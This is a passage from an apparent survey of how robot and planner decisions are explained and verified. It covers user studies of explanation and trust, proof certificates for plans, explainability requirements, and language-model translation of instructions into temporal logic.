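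There is also evidence that teaching can work. One of the classes in Greenman and colleagues' 2024 study got 92 per cent of its answers right on a standard LTL questionnaire after a single lecture. The online tutor gives people more practice. Its wrong options are based on known misconceptions, so a wrong choice shows what the learner needs explained. Its users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025, about 23 per cent of them incorrectly. But these exercises cover single formulas and trajectories, and someone who does well on them might still miss that a set of rules allows a loss.

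A second reply is that the studies don't compare specifications with the alternatives. No participant had to predict a robot's behaviour from a reward function or the weights of a neural network, and people might well have done worse at that. This fairly defends the claim that formulas are *more* readable than other ways of controlling a robot, but it doesn't show that they are readable enough for a person to rely on.

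The best reply is that a program can search the permitted trajectories, so nobody has to imagine them all. If an inspector writes "blue wins" as a formula, the program can look for a trajectory that follows the rules but ends in a loss for blue, and the inspector then has to judge only that trajectory. This is possible because the rules are formal, which is an advantage of specifications even if people can't see all the consequences by reading them. But the inspector must write a correct formula for what they want, which was the hardest task for every group in the 2024 study. And if the formula contains the same misunderstanding as the rules, the program won't detect it.

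## Do explanations lead to better decisions or only to more trust?

Most owners will decide whether to accept their robot's plan after hearing its explanation, without ever reading a formula, so it matters how explanations affect that decision.

Researchers can ask people whether they liked an explanation, trust the robot or feel that they understand it. They can also test people's understanding by asking them questions about a plan or having them predict what the robot will do next. Or they can have people make decisions, such as which plans to reject, and score those decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) sorts user studies in a similar way and notes that their results are often inconsistent. In one experiment it describes, explaining an AI's predictions didn't significantly improve people's performance compared with just showing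 them the AI's confidence.

Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose half of a robot's plans are bad. Without explanations, people accept 70 per cent of the good plans and 40 per cent of the bad ones, and with explanations they accept 90 and 60 per cent. They trust the robot more, but in both cases they correctly accept or reject 65 per cent of its plans. If only one plan in ten were bad, the same change would raise that figure from 69 to 85 per cent. More trust is therefore useful when the robot is reliable, if the bad plans people accept don't do too much harm.

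Studies of other kinds of AI show why the choice of measure matters. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's explanations to visualisations of an AI's decisions raised people's trust and their sense of understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used a harder test in which people estimated what the AI would predict. Only one of three types of explanation produced significantly better understanding than no explanation.

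### Better wording, higher ratings

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their 2019 dialogue system on 89 people recruited online. The participants read five conversations with the robot that bought the glasses but not the watch. They rated how well they understood what it was trying to communicate, how well they understood its decisions, and how far they trusted it to obey norms. There were three versions of the robot's answers:

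- The normal version used the system's own English.
- The literal version came from the same explanation algorithm but pasted the formulas into stock sentences. One answer, for example, contained the words "always not leave the store and holding the glasses".
- The brief version, which the researchers wrote by hand, said only things like "The alternative would have broken more important rules", without naming the alternative or the rules.

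The normal version scored significantly higher than the other two for clarity and perceived understanding. It also scored higher than the literal version for trust. Its higher trust score compared with the brief version was not quite significant (p = 0.06), although the paper reports that hypothesis as confirmed.

Only the comparison between the normal and literal versions isolates the effect of wording, because the brief version also left out information. The literal version included that information but scored no better than the brief one on any of the three questions. This counts against the view that a readable specification is enough of an explanation, since an answer close to the formulas may be complete and still help the listener little. The evidence is indirect, though, because no participant received the specification alone. Participants also didn't have to predict the robot's behaviour,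 and the robot always behaved properly.

### Contrastive answers, full answers and silence

If the best way to justify a plan is to compare it with alternatives, an explanation should help people more when it addresses the alternative they have in mind. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff tests this on agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

Such an agent works through a tree of goals. Some goals require it to complete every branch below them, and others require it to choose one. In Winikoff's example, an agent can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, free coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer gives six reasons:

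- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds the point in the tree where the two options separate. It drops the goals and conditions that apply to both, which leaves two reasons: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the questioner doesn't name an alternative, the program keeps any reason that would help answer the question for at least one possible alternative. In tests on 1,000 random trees, full answers could grow well beyond ten reasons, while the median length of contrastive answers stayed roughly the same.

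Winikoff then showed people six short scenes, three with a robot making pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full answers, another read contrastive answers and another got no explanation. Winikoff excluded 57 people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings, which left 104 for the analysis. The table shows median trust on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
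|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations.)

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two scenes, people who got no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read the full explanation.

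Winikoff suspects that the full answers were too long or complex. When the robot mixed the batter by hand, for instance, the full answer included its goal of making pancakes, while the contrastive answer was only that it had no mixer. Some full answers were also confusing because, in two scenes, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies but its full answer included a task to guide the rescuer.

Short answers could also use the wrong foil, the alternative against which an action is explained. In one scene, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. Most people would want to know why it isn't guiding the rescuer. The contrastive answer instead explained why it was flying to the station rather than charging (it hadn't arrived yet) and didn't mention the low battery. Participants preferred the full answer in that scene. Overall, they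 preferred the contrastive answer in two scenes and the full answer in two, with no significant preference in the others. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

The study supports short answers over long ones when the foil is right, but it doesn't show that a contrastive answer is better than none. It also doesn't test the main claim of the comparison view, because the program selects from the agent's reasons and doesn't work out what the best alternative would have achieved. Since the systems behaved sensibly in all six scenes, the study can't show whether contrastive answers would also increase trust in bad decisions.

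### Choosing between conflicting goals

Researchers can score how well people choose which goals to give up. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues gave people up to 30 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon, a set of deliveries or a Mars rover's work. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and a higher total earned a larger bonus. Participants chose some goals, found out whether a plan could achieve them all, and tried again. Half of them could also ask why a plan left out a certain goal or why no plan existed. Neither the planner nor the explanations took the points into account, so participants had to work out the best combination themselves.

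Each task had 100 participants, many of whom did more than one task. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues describe an earlier version with 40 participants per task in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. The researchers mostly used conflicts among three or more goals, because people easily spot and remember conflicts between two.

| Task | Conflicts | Advantage of having explanations |
|---|---|---|
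| Parent's afternoon | 25 | significant throughout |
| Deliveries | 37 | significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 102 | not significant |

The group with explanations had the higher average score throughout all three tasks. On the rover task, people who had used the tool before did better than newcomers. Explanations also seemed to help these experienced users more, but that difference was not significant by the end. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on every task, including the rover task, where the benefit was unclear, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped.

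The comparison may overstate the benefit of explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and report a dropout rate of 25 per cent among first-time users. Those people may also be less careful in general, and the researchers could not remove similar people from the group without explanations.

This is still the best evidence among these studies that explaining a plan can improve a decision, and it favours the view that people need to see which goals conflict. But that view is mainly about people who don't yet know what they want, and these participants knew exactly how many points each goal was worth. As Eifler and colleagues acknowledge, a standard planner could have found the best combination from those points alone.

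### The same scores with a friendlier interface

Because of that earlier result, Guilhem Fouilhé and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations in the 131-person study in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. They compared the fixed list of questions and template answers with the language-model version, which gave the same information.

The participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The 19 goals were worth 37 points in total, but some conflicted, so the best possible score was 27. Participants couldn't reach that score by just starting with the most valuable goals, because the best combination leaves out the parent's drink with friends, which was worth the maximum of 3 points.

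| | Fixed questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 66 |
| Average score out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but the language model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They had reason to, since they achieved similar scores with half as many questions. However, one question in English could trigger several formal queries, and the language model group's questions produced about 42 formal queries per person. People often asked whether the plan could include any other goals, which made the system check every remaining goal at once. The system often suggested this question, and people took 62 per cent of their questions from its suggestions. A button for the same question might have made the fixed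 list more popular too.

In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The number of questions accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and the correlation doesn't show that asking helped, because keen or capable participants may have both asked more questions and planned better. People in the other group asked twice as many questions, but there was no significant correlation, possibly because clicking on a listed question takes so little effort that the number of clicks is a poor measure of how hard someone is trying. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to vary people's access to explanations at random, as Eifler and colleagues did.

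The language model also adds a new source of error. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the system correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91 of them. Many of the errors were harmless, such as unnecessary requests for clarification. In others, the system skipped the program that calculates the conflicts and passed the question straight to the language model that writes the answers. The researchers didn't measure how accurately that model summarised the conflicts, so the high ratings are no evidence that its answers were correct. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

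### Correcting a mistaken picture of the task

To test model reconciliation, Sreedharan and colleagues first asked 22 people to explain a robot's route through a damaged building by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Most of those who had no limit on what they could say passed on every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most people gave only the corrections needed to make the route look best, as the theory recommends.

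In the second study, 27 people received the explanations. They saw 12 routes on maps that might be out of date and judged whether each route was the best or just workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation.

People who asked for an explanation were usually right. Some explanations showed only that a route was passable, and people generally noticed that these didn't prove it was the best. This is a better sign than a high trust rating, because it means they responded to what the explanation established.

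However, when the robot's route looked worse than another on their map, people didn't ask for an explanation about 40 per cent of the time. This was rarely worth the risk. If an explanation guarantees the right answer, asking for one earns 45 points. Answering without one earns an average of 70*p* − 20, where *p* is the chance of being right, so asking is better unless *p* is above 0.93. Someone who confidently misunderstands the task may therefore miss an explanation that they have to request.

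Sreedharan and colleagues analysed only the decisions of participants who had asked for an explanation, and the study had no comparison group without explanations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Most participants also said that their trust in the robot grew during the study. This trust was justified, because all of the robot's routes were passable. But participants had no other information about the building, so a false correction to the map would probably have convinced them just as well.

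Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, tested whether pictures make such corrections easier to understand. They taught people a delivery task with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong starting place for the package, and asked them to write a plan. Participants then learned about the mistake from text alone or from text with diagrams of the plan and the map. They answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to correct their plan. The results cover the 169 people who passed the attention checks and whose first plan worked in the task as originally taught.

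| | Text | Text with diagrams | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 4.76 | 5.40 | yes |
| Corrected the plan | 62.7% | 69.8% | no |
| Average time to correct it | 251 seconds | 203 seconds | no |

People understood the explanation better with diagrams, but it is not clear that this helped them fix their plans. Eleven people answered at least six of the questions correctly but still failed to produce a working plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, but repairing a plan may also be harder than understanding what is wrong with it. The diagrams were also part of the software for writing plans, so the explanation may not have caused the whole difference.

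These studies show that people can understand and use corrections to their beliefs about a task, but they do not show how much better those people do than people who get no corrections. There is some evidence that people want such corrections. When Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know, 16 per cent of the answers were about conflicts between goals and 14 per cent were about how the task worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

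### Plans that people should reject

| Study | Group without explanations? | Scored task? | Bad plans from the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | no | no | no |
| *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* | yes | no | no |
| Eifler and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* | no | yes | no |
| Sreedharan and colleagues, second study | no | yes | no unworkable ones |
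| Kumar and colleagues | no | yes | no, only participants' own |

None of these studies tested whether an explanation helps people reject a bad plan that the agent recommends. Sreedharan and colleagues came closest, by warning participants that they would lose 400 points if they accepted an unworkable route, but never showed them such a route. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study worked with faulty plans, but they had written the plans themselves and knew something was wrong.

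*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study design that would also work for testing explanations of plans. Participants see an AI's answers to eight questions and earn 25 cents each time they correctly judge whether an answer is right. The kind of explanation they see varies by group.

A version for plans would need to include several kinds of bad plan, because an honest explanation is likely to expose some mistakes and not others. If the shop robot's designers accidentally ranked the goal above the rule against theft and the robot proposes to steal the item, a comparison with leaving empty-handed would show the owner that the robot is about to break a rule to complete an errand. If the robot wrongly believes that it has no money, the explanation "I can't afford it" would alert an owner who has just checked the account but satisfy one who hasn't. And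 if the planner has missed a better plan, a comparison with another of its plans may not reveal the better one either.

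## Can the explanation itself be checked?

A false explanation can be as convincing as a true one, so people need a way to check explanations. Some claims are harder to check than others. Suppose the robot without money comes home with nothing and says that it obeyed the rule against stealing and that no other plan would have done better.

A program called a monitor can check the first claim by reading the robot's trajectory one state at a time and updating the automaton for the formula. The trajectory has only two states. In one the robot is inside the shop, and in the other it is outside with the item still on the shelf. It is never outside with an unpaid item, so it kept the rule. The monitor's work grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

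The second claim is about every possible plan, and there are infinitely many because the robot could pick the item up and put it back any number of times. The owner could run another planner, but it would have to repeat the search and might have bugs of its own. Alternatively, the first planner could supply evidence, called a certificate, for a simpler program to check.

The explanations in earlier sections contain both easy and hard claims.

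| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| This trajectory keeps the rule. | A monitor |
| That alternative would break the rule. | A check that the alternative is possible, then a monitor |
| No plan does better. | A certificate that covers every plan |
| These goals conflict. | A certificate that no plan achieves them all, and a plan for each set with one goal removed |
| The corridor is blocked. | A look at the corridor |

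Kasenberg and colleagues' comparison algorithm gives evidence about two trajectories, but the listener has to trust that the planner found the best available alternative.

### Checking a plan, and checking the checker

A plan can serve as evidence that it works, because a validator such as VAL can check it by running it in the model. But VAL is an ordinary program and could also have errors. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) cites a 2018 validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich formally verified, meaning that a computer checked a mathematical proof of its correctness. Researchers have since formally verified a validator for plans whose actions take time and can overlap.

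The 2020 paper also verifies part of a planner, the step that translates a planning task into a logical formula for another program to solve. Using this verified translation as a reference, the researchers found a bug in Madagascar, an existing planner.

### A certificate that no plan exists

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, describe a certificate for tasks that have no solution. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

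1. The initial state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

An agent that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable task has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all states the agent can reach meets the conditions. That set may be enormous, but a larger set is often easier to describe and works just as well if it also meets the conditions.

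In ShopWorld, the robot without money scored (0, 0), with the goal first and the rule second. The goal's entry can't be higher than 1 and the rule's can't be higher than 0, so the only better score is (1, 0). To get it, the robot would have to finish outside the shop, holding an item it has bought. The planner can prove that this is impossible with the set of all states in which canAfford and bought are both false. The initial state is in the set, since the robot has no money and hasn't bought anything. No goal state is in it, since the robot must have bought the item. That leaves the four actions:

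| Action | Can it lead out of the set? |
|---|---|
| pick up | No, it changes neither canAfford nor bought. |
| put down | No, for the same reason. |
| leave | No, for the same reason. |
| buy | No, the robot can't do this unless canAfford is true. |

The checker needs only these six facts, and it doesn't matter how the planner searched. The set includes some states that can't occur, such as one in which the item is both on the shelf and in the robot's hand, but these don't make the check fail. The checker would reject a badly chosen set, such as all the states in which bought is false, because in some of those states the robot has money and can buy the item.

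This certificate is also a good explanation for a person. The robot had no money, nothing it could do in the shop would change that, and it couldn't buy the item without money. Certificates for larger tasks are rarely so readable. Eriksson and colleagues' program stores the sets as binary decision diagrams, which are networks of yes-or-no questions about the state and can be very large.

### A certificate that no plan is cheaper

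*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to cost. Its certificate describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. The set must include the initial state at a cost of zero, and any action applied to a pair in the set must lead to a pair that is also in the set. The set must not include any goal state at a lower cost than the plan's.

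Suppose a robot with enough money says that it needs at least three steps to bring the item home honestly. One inequality is enough to prove it:

holding + bought + leftStore ≤ number of steps taken

Each proposition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Both sides start at 0. Every action adds 1 to the right-hand side and makes at most one of the three propositions true, so the inequality still holds. In the goal state all three are true, so the robot must have taken at least three steps.

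Dold and colleagues build their certificates from such inequalities, which an existing proof checker can verify. VAL first confirms that the plan works and calculates its cost, then a second program uses the certificate to confirm that no plan costs less. They also show how to make A*, the search algorithm described earlier, write the proof as it runs. In theory, this increases the running time by at most a constant factor. If a bug in A* produces an invalid proof, the checker will reject it, because it relies only on the rules of inference.

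### When certificates get too big

Certificates can take a lot of time and memory. Eriksson and colleagues tested two versions of a planner on 702 unsolvable tasks, allowing the planner 30 minutes per task and the checker four hours.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks proved unsolvable without certificates | 212 | 223 |
| Certificates produced | 136 | 191 |
| Certificates confirmed | 123 | 155 |

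The checker failed to confirm certificates only when it ran out of time or memory. These were early, unoptimised programs, but better ones can't remove the problem entirely. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* points out that some planning tasks have no short certificates unless NP and PSPACE are the same, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problem are different.

Checking an explanation that lists conflicts takes many certificates. For the family's afternoon in the 2026 conversational study, a complete check would take 224 certificates, one for each conflict, and 313 plans, one for each correction, to show that no other conflicts exist.

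These methods are for deterministic tasks. When outcomes depend on chance, a table of state values, such as value iteration produces, can serve as a certificate. If the discount factor is below 1, the checker only has to confirm that no action in any state has a higher expected value than the table lists for that state. But it has to do this for every product state, and the example with ten formulas had about 59 million of them.

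Some planners translate a task into another form before solving it, so the translation needs checking too. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) translate tasks whose actions take time into automata with clocks, for which certificates already exist. A certificate for the automata proves nothing about the original task if the translation is wrong, so they formally verify the translation as well.

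### What a certificate takes for granted

The ShopWorld certificate proves that a robot in the model can't get the item honestly. The proof applies to the real shop only if three unproven assumptions hold.

The environment model may be incomplete. If the shop lets customers pay later, the real robot has an action that the model lacks, and the checker will accept the certificate anyway. The labels may also be wrong. The robot's software might set canAfford to false because it failed to connect to the bank, or set bought to true before the payment has gone through. A monitor uses the same labels, so it would repeat the mistake. Finally, the specification may not match what the owner wanted.

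Certificates are therefore least helpful for explanations that correct someone's beliefs about the task. A program can prove that the path round the courtyard is the best route if the corridor is blocked and the stairs have collapsed, but the supervisor needs a photograph or a second sensor to confirm both conditions.

### Explainability as a requirement on the whole system

Designers may also want to know, before anyone uses a system, whether people will be able to explain what it does. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, propose stating this as a formal requirement. A hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of trajectories taken together. A monitor can check the rule against theft on each trajectory separately. But whether the owner can tell why the robot came home with nothing also depends on which other trajectories were possible. If a trip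 without money looks the same from home as a trip to a shop with empty shelves, the owner can't know which one happened.

Finkbeiner and Siber's example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies for a job in accounting, sales or IT, and the recruiter independently decides which job to fill and whether to hire a man or a woman. The applicant gets an offer if both the job and the applicant's gender match the recruiter's choices. The requirement is that whenever applicants get no offer, they know some combination of job and gender that would have got them one.

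To express this, Finkbeiner and Siber add two kinds of operator to LTL. The first describes what an agent knows, meaning what is true on every trajectory that would have looked the same to the agent so far. The second describes what might have happened if something had been different, judged by the trajectories that differ as little as possible from the actual one.

Suppose a woman applies for the IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If the recruiter reveals this after the decision, she knows that an application for the sales job would have succeeded. If the recruiter keeps it secret, as far as she knows the recruiter might have wanted an accountant or a man, and no single combination would have worked in every case. The system that keeps the recruiter's preference secret therefore fails the requirement, even though both systems make the same offers.

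The requirement can also exclude changes the applicant can't make. If applicants may consider only a different job, not a different gender, even the open system fails the requirement, because sometimes no other job would have helped.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check such requirements for any system with a finite number of states. The running time of their current method can grow as a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how deeply the new operators are nested. They expect practical requirements to need little nesting and plan to build a usable tool.

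A system that passes this test may still be unfair or confusing. The open hiring system, for example, discriminates by gender but lets applicants find out. The test also counts someone as knowing a fact if a perfect reasoner who remembered everything could work it out, and the experiments on reading specifications suggest that real people often couldn't.

### Checking robots that have no reasons to give

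Many robots learn by trial and error and have no formulas that could justify their actions, but an inspector can still write a specification and check their trajectories against it. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) divide the work between regulators and designers. The regulators write rules in STL and check recorded runs, without needing access to the robot's internal workings, and the designers use the results to retrain the robot.

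In one test, the robot was a program that drives in the video game Mario Kart. The researchers recorded 100 runs, checked them against three rules, changed the rewards to penalise speeding and time off the track, and retrained and retested the driver.

| Rule | Runs that kept it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay below 900 metres per minute | 30% | 83% |
| After leaving the track, return within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
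| Finish a lap within 1,100 time steps | 86% | 100% |

STL also measures the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks a rule. By that measure, the worst violation of the track rule was −19 both before and after retraining, which the percentages don't show. Sanano and colleagues also report improvements for a simulated mobile robot and a real one.

This is evidence about behaviour, not reasons, but it may be all a regulator needs. Its main weakness is that it covers only a sample. Even if the driver keeps a rule in all 100 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent, since a driver that fails that often has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 independent runs. All the runs were also on one track with no other drivers, so they are weak evidence of how the driver would behave in traffic.

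### From English into logic

Sanano and colleagues translated the rules into STL by hand, which many people can't do. A language model can do it for them, but then a mistake in the translation undermines every later check.

A translator has to get the logical structure right and also match each phrase to a label that the robot uses, a task called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that includes a request about a "long chair", which the robot's software labels only as a bench. The best translator tested got the logical structure right every time when the phrases were already marked. When it also had to find and ground them, only 46 to 60 per cent of its formulas were correct. A monitor will still return a verdict on a formula with the wrong labels, so the error may go unnoticed.

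The same group then built *GINSIGN* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a system that makes grounding easier. It first chooses one of the four to seven actions the robot can perform, then considers only objects of a type that fits that action. It got 93 to 98 per cent of complete formulas right, compared with 39 to 74 per cent for an earlier system that also did grounding. It was less reliable with unfamiliar vocabulary. In the warehouse tests, its score for matching objects fell from 94 out of 100 to 67 for objects that the researchers had left out of the training data.

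Some of the published error rates reflect faulty tests. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four widely used datasets and found wrong formulas, trivial formulas and ambiguous English. In one dataset, 76 per cent of the test examples also appeared in the training data. A typical ambiguous instruction tells the robot to go first to A, then to B and stay there. It doesn't specify whether the robot may pass through B on its way to A, but the datasets accept only one answer.

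Saha and colleagues' own system prompts two language models for two formulas each and turns the formulas into automata. Like PICK, it then looks for trajectories that some automata accept and others reject, but it uses a language model instead of a person to judge which trajectories the instruction allows. The models revise their formulas until they largely agree. On two datasets without the ambiguous examples, the system was right 96 and 100 per cent of the time. The same models given only a few worked examples were right 93 and 97 per cent of the time, so most of the accuracy came from the models.

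Real rules are harder to translate into formulas. Saha and colleagues applied the system to 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words, compared with nine words in an established dataset of robot instructions. The initial formulas for a given text all had the same meaning for 87 per cent of the robot instructions but only 25 per cent of the laws. For 106 of the final formulas, reviewers judged whether one of the shortest trajectories that the formula forbids broke the law, and they were sure that it did in 89 cases. This test can show that a formula forbids something legal, but not that it allows something illegal, which is the more dangerous mistake in a rule for self-driving cars.

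### Translators that can decline

A translator that is often wrong can still be useful if it declines the instructions it is likely to get wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability to existing translators, including GPT-5.2, which made mistakes in 48 per cent of its STL translations even when given 20 examples.

The system obtains five translations of an instruction into a formula and measures how well they agree. It also has one language model turn the chosen formula back into English and another compare the result with the original instruction. It combines the two scores and accepts the formula only if the combined score passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using translations they already know to be right or wrong.

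The user chooses a limit on the probability that the system accepts a wrong formula. With a limit of 10 per cent, the system accepted 35 per cent of the STL instructions. The 10 per cent is a share of all instructions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. Out of 100 instructions, the system could accept 35 and get ten of them wrong, which means 29 per cent of the formulas a robot would use would be wrong. That is better than 48 per cent but still too high for a safety rule. On the LTL instructions, where GPT-5.2 was wrong at least half the time, the system declined everything at this limit.

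The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new instructions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Wang and colleagues tested the system on instructions of a different difficulty, the rate of accepted errors rose to between 11 and 15 per cent. A filter for unusual instructions brought the rate below 10 per cent in four of six tests.

Agreement between translations is only weak evidence that they are right. Even when GPT-5.2 gave consistent answers, 37.5 per cent were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Some of these may reflect errors in the benchmark, which gives conflicting formulas for 114 of its instructions. But a model can also mistranslate a sentence the same way five times, which is a good reason to send doubtful instructions to a person.

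### From logic back into English

A certificate covers the formal answer, but most owners will read only the English version, and a small change in wording can make that version wrong. If the glasses and the watch conflict, the robot can bring either one but not both. If a language model words this as "the robot can't bring the glasses or the watch", the owner will think the robot can bring neither. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't support that sentence.

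Models can't yet check the English reliably. In Wang and colleagues' STL tests, comparing the back-translation with the instruction gave a wrong formula a worse score than a correct one only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure covers the whole process, including the comparison, so it doesn't show how often the English was wrong.

Fixed templates avoid most such errors, but their language is stiffer. Another option is to keep the fluent answer and attach the plan or trajectory behind it. An owner who sees that one plan brings the glasses and another brings the watch can tell that the sentence describing the plans is wrong.

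### Plans and reasons from language models

A language model can also write the plan, and it will usually give a reason if asked. The planner described earlier chooses a plan by its satisfaction vector, so when it cites that vector, it gives the actual basis for the choice. A language model can write a plan without comparing it with anything, and the reason it gives may not be what led to the plan. More capable models may write better plans, but a good plan doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one.

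The plan itself is no harder to check than any other. Before the robot moves, a validator can run the plan in the environment model, and a monitor can report any step that breaks a rule to the language model, which can then try again. Choi and colleagues' program can also check a mission for impossible requirements before a vehicle sets out.

Passing such checks doesn't make a plan good. If a robot with enough money leaves the shop immediately, a monitor will report that it kept the rule and missed the goal, but it still takes a search to find out that the robot could have bought the item.

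Having the same language model write both the plan and the formula is also risky. The model might write the faulty goal "F leftStore and F holding" and a plan that satisfies it but leaves the item in the shop, and the plan would pass the check. A formula that someone has approved separately is a much better test.

People can test a stated reason by changing the facts. If a language model's stated reason for a robot leaving without buying an item is that it had no money, they can give the robot money in a simulation and generate a new plan. Because the model's answers can vary, they should repeat the test several times, both with and without money. If the robot consistently buys the item when it has money and leaves when it doesn't, the lack of money probably affected the original plan, although other things may have too.

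A language model can support a claim that no better plan exists by generating a certificate for a checker to verify, so the claim doesn't require trust in the model. For the robot without money, the model could generate the set of states in which canAfford and bought are both false, and the checker would confirm the same six facts as before. The proof would be equally valid if the set were a guess.
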